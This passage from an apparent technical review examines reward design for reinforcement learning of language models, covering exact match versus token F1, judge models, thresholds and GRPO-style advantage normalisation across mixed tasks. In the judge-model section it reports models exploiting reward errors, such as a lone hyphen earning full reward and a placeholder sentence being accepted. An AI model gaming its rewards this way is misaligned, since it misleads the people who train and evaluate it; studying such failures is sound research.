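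They suggest this happens because exact match produces too many dead groups. Early in training, about 4.7% of responses were exactly right. If every question had that chance of success, 79% of groups of five would contain no correct answer, so all five responses would get the same reward. Token F1 would still give many of those responses different scores, based on how many words they got right.

Jayadas and colleagues do not treat this mechanism as established, because they did not record the spread of rewards within each group. They found that exact match gave the smallest gradients at every seed, as expected if the mechanism is right, but other differences between the rewards could have the same effect. They also used only groups of five. With groups of 16, the share of groups with no correct answer would fall from 79% to 46% under the same assumption, so sampling more responses might help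 as much as changing the reward.

On the benchmarks that require several facts, the model trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on F1 and 5.0% for the one trained on F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was the most accurate, though each model finished a different set of questions. Its main weakness was therefore failing to reach an answer. Exact match gives a wrong answer 0, the same as an unfinished attempt, while F1 often gives a wrong answer some credit.

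The same experiment shows why reward curves should not be compared across reward functions. At seed 44, F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exactly correct answers during training, 20.5%. The floor raised the reward by giving credit for well-formed wrong answers.

Larger search agents gave the opposite result. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained 3B and 7B models with PPO. At 7B, the model trained on exact match scored 42.2% on exact match and 49.6% on F1, while the model trained on F1 scored 39.1% and 47.1%. At 3B, the model trained on exact match was ahead by less than a point on both measures. The F1 runs became unstable because the model increasingly gave no answer.

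Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute this to a missing answer earning the same 0 as a wrong one. But that is also true of exact match, so it cannot explain why F1 did worse. They then subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward whenever the model did not search and another 0.1 whenever it did not answer. With these penalties, the 7B model scored 42.9% on exact match and 52.5% on F1, both higher than with the exact-match reward. They did not test an exact-match reward with the same penalties, so the penalties alone might account for the lead.

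Model size does not seem to explain the disagreement. Jayadas and colleagues cite another comparison at 7B in which F1 did better, and their own 0.8B model kept answering even when F1 had no floor. The algorithm might matter, since dead groups are not a problem under PPO. In a joint run under GRPO, though, an exact-match reward for free text could leave most free-text groups dead, and closed questions would then dominate the updates.

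### Judge models

A good judge model can accept the paraphrase in the chest X-ray example and reject the nodule. Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, use one to train medical models on about 51,000 questions about images. The judge, a 4B language model, compares the final answer with the reference and returns yes or no. The full reward for a response has four two-valued parts, with these approximate weights:

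- 0.51 if the judge says yes
- 0.34 if the answer's embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the reference
- 0.10 for correct format
- 0.045 for correctly naming the type of image, such as X-ray or MRI

Each part of the reward has only two possible values, but the total is graded. A response with the right format and image type earns 0.145 if it fails both tests of meaning, 0.49 if it passes only the embedding test, 0.66 if it passes only the judge, and 1 if it passes both.

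The next table shows average scores, in percent, for models trained with different versions of this reward. All versions include the format part. A larger language model marked the test answers.

| Reward | Text-only benchmarks | Image benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.5 | 37.6 | 57.0 |
| String match | 66.0 | 38.2 | 56.2 |
| Embedding only | 64.0 | 40.9 | 55.8 |
| Judge only | 66.6 | 40.0 | 57.2 |
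| Judge and embedding | 68.6 | 41.0 | 58.9 |
| All four parts | 68.7 | 43.1 | 59.7 |

Training with either string match or embedding similarity as the reward made the model worse overall. But the entire decline was on text-only questions, and the training data contained only image questions. On image benchmarks, every trained version outperformed the original model, and the embedding reward did slightly better than the judge.

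The differences between the better versions are small. The overall average ranged from 57.9 to 58.9 as weight shifted between the judge and the embedding test, and Mullappilly and colleagues consider these results similar. By that standard, the 0.8-point overall gain from rewarding the image type is also small, though the gain on image benchmarks was 2.1 points.

The table also leaves out the worst failures, because it uses checkpoints from before the models began to exploit errors in their rewards. When the embedding test was the main reward, a single hyphen received the full reward against the reference "Renal artery". When the judge was the main reward, it accepted a sentence with an unfilled placeholder in place of an organ's name.

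Exploits like these are more dangerous than random marking errors. Suppose a judge randomly accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. Good answers still earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the expected update points in the right direction and is 20% weaker. But a kind of bad answer that the judge always accepts earns 1 every time, so training makes it more common. Combining two tests reduces this risk when a bad answer that passes one is unlikely to pass the other. Mullappilly and colleagues also give no embedding reward to answers that are very short or mostly punctuation. They report that the combined reward made training more stable, though combining only the judge and the embedding test left some instability.

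### Turning a graded score into pass or fail

The embedding test in MediX-R1 converts a graded similarity to 0 or 1. This helps when small differences in the score are mostly noise, because per-group normalisation can turn them into large advantages. Suppose five responses have similarities of 0.83, 0.84, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, the first three get 0 and the last two get 1, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.84 no longer affects the reward.

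With a threshold of 0.8, all five answers pass and get the same reward, so the group provides no learning signal. The right threshold depends on the embedding model. In the ARMed experiments, even the untrained 3B model's answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 on PathVQA, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have passed most of them. Mullappilly and colleagues use a different embedding model, for which 0.8 may be reasonable, and they recommend calibrating the threshold.

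A threshold also discards the differences between scores on either side of it. A response that scores 0.81 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.99, so training does not improve it further. Below the threshold, a near miss gets the same 0 as nonsense, which leaves many hard questions with dead groups. For boxes, a common threshold is an IoU of 0.5. In the earlier example with boxes 10 units wide, an error of 3 units passes and an error of 4 fails.

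Judges with intermediate categories raise the same problem. A two-valued reward can't give half a point, as Lau and colleagues did when a model answered "right lung" and the correct answer was "right upper lobe". If that answer passes, the model has no reason to name the lobe, and if it fails, the model gets no credit for finding the correct side. The developer can treat intermediate categories differently from one another. For example, if false findings do more harm than omissions, an incomplete answer could pass while an answer with one false finding fails.

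The cleanest test of this choice would train two models on the same score, one with the graded version and one with a threshold. The search-agent experiments come close, because exact match is essentially token F1 with a threshold of 1, apart from word order. Their results conflict, since the graded version did better at 0.8B but the two-valued version did better at 7B until penalties were added. ARMed instead starts with a graded score and applies a steep curve that works much like a soft threshold, which gained at most 1.4 points over the plain score.

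The better choice probably depends on where the threshold falls among the scores of the model's current answers. Early in training, the 0.8B model gave almost no responses with an F1 of 1, so a threshold there discarded nearly all the information. A threshold near the middle of the model's scores discards much less. Before training, a developer can check this by sampling several responses to each question, as *Mixed-R1* does to filter its data, and counting how many groups contain both passes and fails.

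## How the spread of rewards sets the size of each update

Two reward functions can rank the same responses in the same order and still produce updates of very different sizes. The size of an update depends on how much the rewards within a group differ, and exact-match rewards usually differ much more than similarity scores. When a model is trained on both kinds of question together, those scored by exact match can therefore influence it more than those scored by similarity, even if every batch contains equal numbers of both.

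### From reward differences to the update

Suppose the algorithm subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the spread. Write d_i for ∇ log π(y_i|x), the direction in parameter space that makes response i more likely. A group of G responses with mean reward r̄ then contributes

g = (1/G) Σ (r_i − r̄) d_i

The differences r_i − r̄ sum to zero, so subtracting the average direction d̄ from every d_i leaves g unchanged:

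g = (1/G) Σ (r_i − r̄)(d_i − d̄)

The vector g is the covariance between the rewards and the directions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most σ × D, where σ is the within-group standard deviation of the rewards and D is the root-mean-square distance of the directions from their average. If the responses stay the same but every difference in reward shrinks by a factor of 19, g becomes exactly 19 times shorter.

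For exact-match rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula. If k of the G responses are correct, the spread is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Let d̄₊ be the average direction of the correct responses and d̄₋ that of the wrong ones. The group then contributes

g = σ² (d̄₊ − d̄₋) without division by the spread

g = σ (d̄₊ − d̄₋) with division

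The first line has σ² where the general bound has σ, because the contrast d̄₊ − d̄₋ also depends on how many responses are correct. If only one or two are correct, their average direction is a noisy estimate, and the noise lengthens the contrast. When directions vary mostly at random, the total length of an undivided update therefore falls roughly in proportion to σ as a group becomes more lopsided. The part that reflects a consistent difference between right and wrong answers falls in proportion to σ².

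### Three groups of eight

The table compares the earlier pass/fail group, in which two of eight answers are correct, with two groups of similarity scores. In the similarity group, the scores run from 0.62 to 0.69 in steps of 0.01. In the near-tied group, two responses score 0.66 and six score 0.65.

| Group | Spread | Reward minus mean | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0.433 | +0.75 (two), −0.25 (six) | +1.73 (two), −0.58 (six) |
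| Similarity | 0.023 | −0.035 to +0.035 | −1.53 to +1.53 |
| Near-tied | 0.004 | +0.0075 (two), −0.0025 (six) | +1.73 (two), −0.58 (six) |

Without division, the pass/fail group has about 19 times the influence of the similarity group if the directions of their responses vary equally. In a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of group, the free-text questions would contribute about 5% of the total influence.

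Per-group normalisation removes this imbalance by making the average squared advantage 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. But in the similarity group, a difference of 0.01 in score between neighbouring responses then becomes a difference of 0.44 in advantage, while a right and a wrong answer in the pass/fail group differ by 2.31 in advantage. A similarity gap of about 0.05 therefore counts as much as the gap between right and wrong, and in the near-tied group a gap of only 0.01 counts as much.

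### Bunched scores: slow learning or amplified noise

If the algorithm does not divide by the spread, bunched scores make learning slow. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the length of the expected gradient for one prompt is at most

6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the maximum response length, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to its parameters, and σ is the spread over all responses the model might give. Applying the covariance argument with the same γ gives a limit proportional to σ itself, which is tighter when σ is small. Neither limit depends on the average reward, so a prompt that the model answers badly can still produce almost no gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves the balance between prompts as it was.

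Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Three datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model on them. Raising the learning rate did not adequately fix the problem, but supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the examples let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

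A later experiment separated the spread of a reward from its accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using an algorithm that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the spread. They used a strong reward model as the "true" reward and built a version of it that ranked every pair of responses correctly but kept the scores close together.

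| Reward used in training | Average variance of rewards for one prompt | Pairs of the model's own responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward models (five) | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward with scores pushed together | 0.11 | 100% |

The true reward rose more slowly with the bunched version than with less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two epochs, training with one of the trained reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. Across the reward models, reward variance, normalised to a common scale, correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the model's own responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which Razin, Wang and colleagues built to be accurate but slow, so the negative sign means little. Accuracy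 matters more in longer runs, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall.

GRPO's division would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores, so it avoids much of this slowdown, but it also gives noise full weight. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in models that generate images. Reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores, and the division turned the tiny gaps into large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call "illusory advantage". As training continued, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark with one reward model and oversaturated with another.

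After division by σ, a group with bunched rewards gets an update of about the usual size, because σ shrinks along with the reward differences it measures. The harm is that most of this update may be noise. They also derive that the gradient is proportional to 1/σ, which suggests that bunched groups get the largest updates, but the derivation holds the reward differences fixed while σ shrinks.

Suppose a scorer makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the true quality of the responses in one group has a standard deviation of 0.10, errors account for 4% of the variance in their scores. If the standard deviation of true quality in a second group is 0.01, errors account for 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores gives both groups the same influence on the update, although the second would otherwise have less than a quarter of the first's.

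A systematic preference in the reward, such as slightly higher scores for darker images, does more harm than random errors. When the responses are otherwise alike, dividing by the spread of rewards makes this preference affect the update as much as a real difference in quality would.

Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A different reward model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. They argue that this helps partly because win rates are more spread out. For eight responses with a consistent ranking, the win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, with a spread of 0.33. But dividing by that spread gives the same advantages as in the similarity group, from −1.53 to +1.53. Win rates can therefore improve on evenly spaced scores only if the comparisons rank the responses more accurately. Their method gained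 5.84% on a benchmark they built themselves, which may well reflect better rankings.

A simpler option is to add a constant to the denominator. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on long documents, uses σ + δ, with a small δ for numerical stability. With a δ of 0.05, the advantages in the pass/fail group would shrink by 10% and those in the similarity group by 69%. But the unit of the reward would matter again, so a δ that suits scores out of 1 would have almost no effect on scores out of 100.

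### Easy and hard questions

Closed questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly have a small spread of rewards, so dividing by the spread also increases their weight relative to questions of medium difficulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but omits the division. It also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, a step that had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers.

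The table shows how the division affects groups of eight. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers.

| Correct answers | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Factor with division (σ) | Factor without (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
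| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains the bias by saying that division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder" than evenly split ones. This is true of single responses, since the one correct answer in the top row gets +2.65. For the group as a whole, an even split still has the largest factor, but division reduces it from 2.3 times the factor for a 7–1 split to 1.5 times.

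With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the pass rate p averaged over questions, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore weights a small improvement in a question's pass rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect from 215,608 maths problems with known pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 14% of the total update without division and 25% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14% and 17%. The bias is smaller in practice because many groups at the extremes are dead.

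Extra weight on hard questions can also be useful. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the questions reached a pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. However, each simulated question had its own single parameter, so training on one could not affect another. Dr. GRPO also takes smaller steps at the same learning rate, because σ² is at most half of σ, which may explain part of the gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained real language models on maths and found that Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers while keeping accuracy about the same. They removed both divisions at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the spread.

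The table also shows how skewed two-valued advantages can be. If seven of eight answers are marked correct, the remaining one gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest in the group by magnitude. If the verifier rejected that answer only because of its wording, training pushes hard against a correct response. In the similarity group, no advantage exceeds 1.53 in either direction.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines a related distortion. Only mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, produce nonzero advantages, so the average advantage of a correct answer in those groups is too small on hard questions and too large on sufficiently easy ones. For a question with a 5% pass rate, the advantage of a correct answer should be √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36, but in a group of eight it is at most 2.65. At a 95% pass rate, it should be 0.23, but in a mixed group of eight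 it is at least 0.38. Dividing by the spread rescales these errors without removing them.

### Which reward dominates without division

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two algorithms on maths questions with exact-match rewards. With only one type of reward, omitting the division could not upset the balance between types. It can when a run mixes exact-match and graded rewards, but two teams disagree about which type gains influence. Feng and colleagues write that exact-match tasks such as mathematics dominate and graded tasks such as locating objects lose influence, whereas Lv and colleagues write that graded metrics such as token F1 have higher variance and outweigh exact match and multiple choice.

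A short calculation shows when each could be right. If a reward r lies between 0 and 1, then r² is never greater than r, and the two are equal only at 0 and 1. For a mean reward m, the average of r² is therefore at most m. The variance is the average of r² minus m², so it is at most

m − m² = m(1 − m)

Only two-valued rewards reach this limit. An exact-match reward therefore has a larger spread than a graded reward with the same mean that sometimes falls between 0 and 1. A graded reward can have the larger spread only if the closed question's pass rate is much closer to 0 or 1 than the graded reward's mean is.

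The next table shows how extreme the pass rate has to be.

| Spread of the graded reward | The closed question has a smaller spread if its pass rate is |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | below 0.1% or above 99.9% |
| 0.1 | below 1% or above 99% |
| 0.2 | below 4% or above 96% |
| 0.3 | below 10% or above 90% |
| 0.4 | below 20% or above 80% |

At a pass rate of 95%, the exact-match reward has a spread of √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.22, so a token F1 reward with a spread of 0.3 would have about 1.4 times as much influence. A spread of 0.3 is plausible for F1 on short answers, where many scores are exactly 0 or 1. BERTScore had a spread of about 0.03 in the ARMed experiments, so it could outweigh only closed questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

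This calculation uses the pass rate on a single question. A dataset with an average accuracy of 50% could consist of questions the model answers correctly half the time, each with a spread of 0.5, or of equal numbers of questions it always gets right and always gets wrong, all with a spread of zero. The overall accuracy of a closed task is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

Differences between the two training runs probably explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt and discard groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong. Every remaining pass/fail group has a spread of at least 0.33, more than most graded rewards reach. Lv and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model always solved about 31% of their questions and never solved 11%, so pass/fail rewards on those questions had no spread.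 If many of them are closed questions, the average spread for closed questions could easily fall below that of F1 rewards.

Graded rewards have higher variance than exact-match rewards only when the model nearly always or nearly never answers the closed questions correctly. Almost four fifths of the questions in *GoLongRL* have exact-match rewards, so closed questions could dominate the total update even if each one had less influence than an F1 question.

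The opposite rule also has an exception in *OneThinker*. Its image segmentation reward adds three scores that each go up to 1, and its video segmentation reward adds four, so the limit of m(1 − m) does not apply. Without division, a segmentation group could have a larger spread than any pass/fail group simply because the scores are added instead of averaged. Equal spreads would not guarantee equal gradients, as Wu and colleagues' measurements on tasks with checkable answers suggest.

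### Dead groups

With per-group normalisation, the size of the spread stops mattering unless it is zero. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a group of G pass/fail responses is dead is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a pass rate of 90%, the chance that all eight responses to a closed question get the same reward, and so produce no reward gradient, is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43%. In a batch of 100 closed and 100 free-text questions, about 57 of the closed questions therefore produce a reward gradient. If rewards vary within every free-text group, all 100 free-text questions produce one too, so the groups that contribute to the update are about 36% closed and 64% free-text.

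The next table gives the same calculation for other pass rates and for groups of 16. "Closed share" is the fraction of gradient-producing groups that come from closed questions, assuming an equal mixture of closed and free-text questions and that every free-text group produces a gradient.

| Pass rate | Dead, 8 responses | Closed share, 8 responses | Dead, 16 responses | Closed share, 16 responses |
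|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 10% | 47% | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| 95% | 66% | 25% | 44% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 7% | 85% | 13% |

Hard questions have the same problem, since a pass rate of 10% gives the same figures as 90%. As a model learns the closed questions, free text accounts for more of each update, even though the data stays the same. This need not harm the closed task, because the model has little left to learn from a question it passes 99% of the time. The shift also partly corrects itself. If training on free text lowers that pass rate to 90%, the share of groups that produce a gradient rises from 8% to 57%, and closed questions regain influence.

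The actual dead rate can be far higher than the average pass rate suggests. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. Before training, they sampled eight rewrites per question, ran each search once, and scored the same results with several reward functions. The last column shows how often the answer appeared in the top three results after training with each reward.

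| Reward | Groups with some spread | Answer in top three after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the top ten results contain the answer, otherwise 0 | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| A few steps based on recall | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Retrieval score plus a rubric based on expert judgments | 43.9% to 44.6% | 73.6% to 74.0% |

Searching with the original question put the answer in the top ten results 83% of the time. If every rewrite independently had that same chance, about 77% of groups would be mixed under the two-valued reward, but Bansal and colleagues measured only 6.5%. Most questions were evidently either easy or hard for all eight rewrites. In a separate count, 18% of groups contained only failures. If that figure applies to the same sample, about three quarters of groups contained only successes.

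More than half of the groups with graded rewards also had no spread in reward and so produced no gradient, even though free-text groups are assumed to always have some. The most likely reason is that the untrained model often wrote the same query several times, and any fixed reward function gives identical queries identical scores. Even so, if half the questions had used the two-valued reward and half the continuous retrieval score, 14% of the groups that produce a gradient would have come from the two-valued questions and 86% from the continuous ones.

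Having more groups with some spread in their rewards did not necessarily improve results. The continuous retrieval score produced a gradient for six times as many groups as the two-valued reward, and the trained model found the answer more often, but only about as often as when the question was left unchanged. Adding the rubric raised the share of useful groups by about three percentage points and the success rate by about two. The higher success rate probably came from the rubric's criteria, since the share of useful groups rose so little.

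Larger groups reduce the problem but take more compute. For the maths problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, 44% of groups of eight would be dead, compared with 17% of groups of 64. Another 64 attempts per problem would not help much with the 11% that the model solved every time or never in the recorded attempts. The benefit also depends on difficulty. For a question with a 50% pass rate, the average factor σ for a group of eight is 93% of its value for a very large group. For a question with a 5% pass rate, it is 54%, and reaching 95% would take 69 responses.

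### Filtering and resampling

Discarding dead groups saves computation and keeps them from diluting the batch average, but it does not restore the intended mixture of closed and free-text groups. In the earlier batch with a 90% pass rate, filtering leaves 57 closed and 100 free-text groups, the same ratio that contributed to the update without filtering.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, replaces the discarded groups by sampling more prompts until the batch is full. If the replacements come from the original equal mixture, 43% of the new closed groups are also dead, so closed groups still make up only about 36% of the full batch. To restore an even balance, the training program has to refill each kind of question separately. For every closed group it keeps, it must sample about 1.8 at a pass rate of 90% and 13 at a pass rate of 99%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, resampling gave the fastest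 progress on the hardest questions, but the program had to generate 3.5 times as many groups.

Separate refilling also changes which closed questions the model practises. Questions it has mastered rarely produce mixed groups, so the batch fills with questions it sometimes gets wrong. This is usually desirable, but questions with ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers may also stay mixed for a long time, and refilling would select those too. Instead of discarding groups with identical rewards, an algorithm can compare each reward with a fixed value rather than the group mean. A group of eight correct answers then still produces an update that makes them more likely.

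Filtering out groups with identical rewards works well for closed questions because pass/fail groups of eight have either no spread or a spread of at least 0.33. Graded groups can have spreads between those values. A group with seven responses scored 0.650 and one scored 0.651 would pass the filter, and dividing by the spread would give the 0.651 response an advantage of +2.65. To remove such groups, the developer has to set a minimum spread for each graded reward, ideally based on how much its scores vary among answers that an expert would consider equally good.

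## Normalising rewards task by task

Dividing by each group's own spread gives a group of nearly identical descriptions as much influence as a group of right and wrong answers. Leaving out the division lets the reward with the larger spread dominate. Task-level normalisation is a compromise. The algorithm still subtracts the group mean from each reward, but it divides by one spread estimated for the whole task:

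A_i = (r_i − group mean) / σ_task

Suppose σ_task is 0.40 for closed questions and 0.10 for free-text ones. The pass/fail group with two correct answers out of eight gets advantages of +1.88 and −0.63, close to its per-group values. The near-tied free-text group, with two responses at 0.66 and six at 0.65, gets +0.075 and −0.025, where per-group normalisation gave +1.73 and −0.58. A free-text group whose scores vary by a typical amount for its task still has about as much influence as a typical closed-question group.

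### A precedent from video games

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games with very different scoring systems. The running average of the agent's returns (its discounted future rewards) passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns in each game and uses them to rescale the updates to the policy and the value function. When these statistics change, it adjusts the value network's last layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same.

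On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, PopArt raised the median score across games from 59.7% to 110.7% with rewards clipped to a narrow range, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards. Predicting values separately for each game, without the rescaling, gave no improvement.

Hessel and colleagues explain that the size of an update depends on the scale of the rewards, how often they occur and how well the agent already plays. Because the agent keeps improving, multiplying each Atari game's rewards by a fixed factor cannot keep the games in balance. The same applies to language model tasks, but most of their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so there is much less imbalance to correct than in Atari.

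### EMA-GRPO: a moving average of all rewards

EMA-GRPO, which Feng and colleagues developed for OneThinker, uses an exponential moving average (EMA). At each training step, it does the following for each task:

1. It computes the mean μ of all the task's rewards in the batch, and the mean ν of their squares.
2. It updates two moving averages: m₁ becomes 0.99 m₁ + 0.01 μ, and m₂ becomes 0.99 m₂ + 0.01 ν.
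3. It computes the task's spread, σ_task = √(m₂ − m₁²).
4. It subtracts the group mean from each reward, divides by σ_task, and clips the result to between −5 and 5.

The printed formula for ν omits the square, evidently by mistake. This makes no difference for exact-match rewards, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. But for similarity scores with a mean of 0.65, the printed formula would give a spread of 0.48 however closely the scores were bunched.

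With a decay of 0.99, a batch loses half its weight in the average after about 69 steps. This slow decay smooths out noise, but the first estimates can be poor. If both averages start at zero, a closed task with a 50% pass rate has an estimated spread of 0.07 after one step, although the true spread is 0.5. A correct answer would then get an advantage of about 7 instead of 1. Feng and colleagues clip the advantages because σ_task is unreliable at this stage.

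### TMN-Reweight: typical spread, then difficulty

TMN-Reweight, the method of Lv and colleagues, uses only the current batch. It computes the within-group spread σ_u for each prompt u, then takes the root mean square over the task's n prompts:

σ_task = √( (1/n) Σ σ_u² )

After dividing by this value, it adjusts the advantages for difficulty:

1. It blends the group's mean reward with the task's mean reward, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.
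2. It finds the share p̂ of the group's responses that score above this blend.
3. It computes a weight w = exp(0.5 − p̂), which is above 1 for hard prompts and below 1 for easy ones.
4. It multiplies positive advantages by w and divides negative ones by w.

The table shows both stages applied to groups of ten from a closed task. Half the questions have a 10% pass rate and half have a 90% pass rate, so σ_task is 0.3.

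| Correct answers | w | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.49 | +3.00, becomes +4.48 | −0.33, becomes −0.22 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.67 | +0.33, becomes +0.22 | −3.00, becomes −4.48 |

Lv and colleagues use the weights to reinforce rare successes on hard questions and to learn more from unexpected failures on easy ones. But the weights also bring back part of the bias that task-level normalisation removes. They widen the gap between a right and a wrong answer by 41% in both rows, but leave it unchanged on a question with five correct answers, where w is 1. Per-group normalisation would make the gap 67% larger on these easy and hard questions than on the evenly split one.

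### The two estimates can differ widely

EMA-GRPO's spread, unlike TMN-Reweight's, includes differences between prompts. In the closed task above, half of all rewards are 1 and half are 0, so EMA-GRPO divides by 0.5. TMN-Reweight divides by the spread within each group, which is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The total variance of 0.25 is the sum of 0.09 within prompts and 0.16 between them.

The next table compares three closed tasks with the same average accuracy, assuming large groups and no difficulty weights. "Typical advantage" is the root mean square of the advantage over all responses.

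| Pass rates in the task | σ_task, EMA-GRPO | σ_task, TMN-Reweight | Typical advantage, EMA-GRPO | Typical advantage, TMN-Reweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Half 1%, half 99% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Graded tasks have the same problem when some references are easier to match than others. If a free-text task's similarity scores have a spread of 0.05 within groups and its group means have a spread of 0.15, EMA-GRPO divides by 0.16 and the typical advantage is 0.3. The task would then have about a third of the influence of a closed task whose questions all have a 50% pass rate, which is the kind of imbalance EMA-GRPO is meant to remove. Lv and colleagues divide by the within-group spread instead, because differences between prompts do not contribute to the gradient.

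### The cleanest comparison

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a training recipe for long documents, subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of all the task's rewards in the current batch. EMA-GRPO estimates the standard deviation in the same way but also uses earlier batches. Each QwenLong-L1.5 batch contains equal numbers of questions from five task types. The ablation compares three divisors on a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same balanced sampling each time. MRCR is a retrieval test with partial credit, and CorpusQA requires combining information from many documents.

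| Divisor | Average of six benchmarks | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of each group | 56.9 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Spread of the whole batch | 57.5 | 48.4 | 60.3 |
| Spread of each task in the batch | 58.6 | 53.2 | 60.9 |

Dividing by the spread of rewards within each task, rather than within each group, improved all six benchmarks. Comparing the task divisor with the whole-batch divisor is more informative about mixed rewards, because both preserve differences between easy and hard questions but only the task divisor puts the tasks on a common scale. Switching from the whole-batch divisor to the task divisor raised the MRCR score by 4.8 points, as one would expect if a shared divisor had suited the graded reward badly. However, two of the other five benchmarks got worse, and the table reports only one score per setting.

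*QwenLong-L1.5* also attributes part of the gain to task-level spreads, which are usually larger and so prevent excessive updates. Adam would largely cancel a uniform reduction in the gradient, so any such benefit probably comes from smaller updates on groups with unusually small spreads.

### Better balance, small gains

To measure the balance between tasks, Lv and colleagues ran the model once over their data and computed the average absolute advantage for each of nine tasks. The coefficient of variation across tasks (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.54 without division, 0.34 with per-group normalisation and 0.18 with task-level normalisation.

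Per-group normalisation cancels the scale of the rewards, so the variation that remains must come from dead groups and from lopsided groups, where most advantages are small. Task-level normalisation partly compensates for dead groups, because their zero spreads lower σ_task and so raise the advantages of the remaining groups. If 43% of groups are dead, those advantages rise by about 32%.

The better balance had little effect on the benchmarks. The average score rose from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0 with TMN-Reweight. The score rose 4.5 points on CorpusQA and fell 2.0 on MRCR, and the average change on the five benchmarks other than CorpusQA was almost zero. On MRCR and CorpusQA questions with more than 128,000 tokens of text, TMN-Reweight did slightly worse than GRPO at every length tested.

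Lv and colleagues never tested task-level normalisation without the difficulty weights, so even the 0.8 points may not come from the normalisation. They varied the share of the group's own mean in the blend. Using only the group mean gave an average of 61.5 and using only the task mean gave 61.3, both below plain GRPO. Except in dead groups, this setting should have no effect on exact-match questions, because a reward of 1 is always above the blend and a reward of 0 never is. It can therefore change the weights on only about a fifth of the training questions. Either the model is very sensitive to how those questions are weighted, or scores vary by a point or more from run to run.

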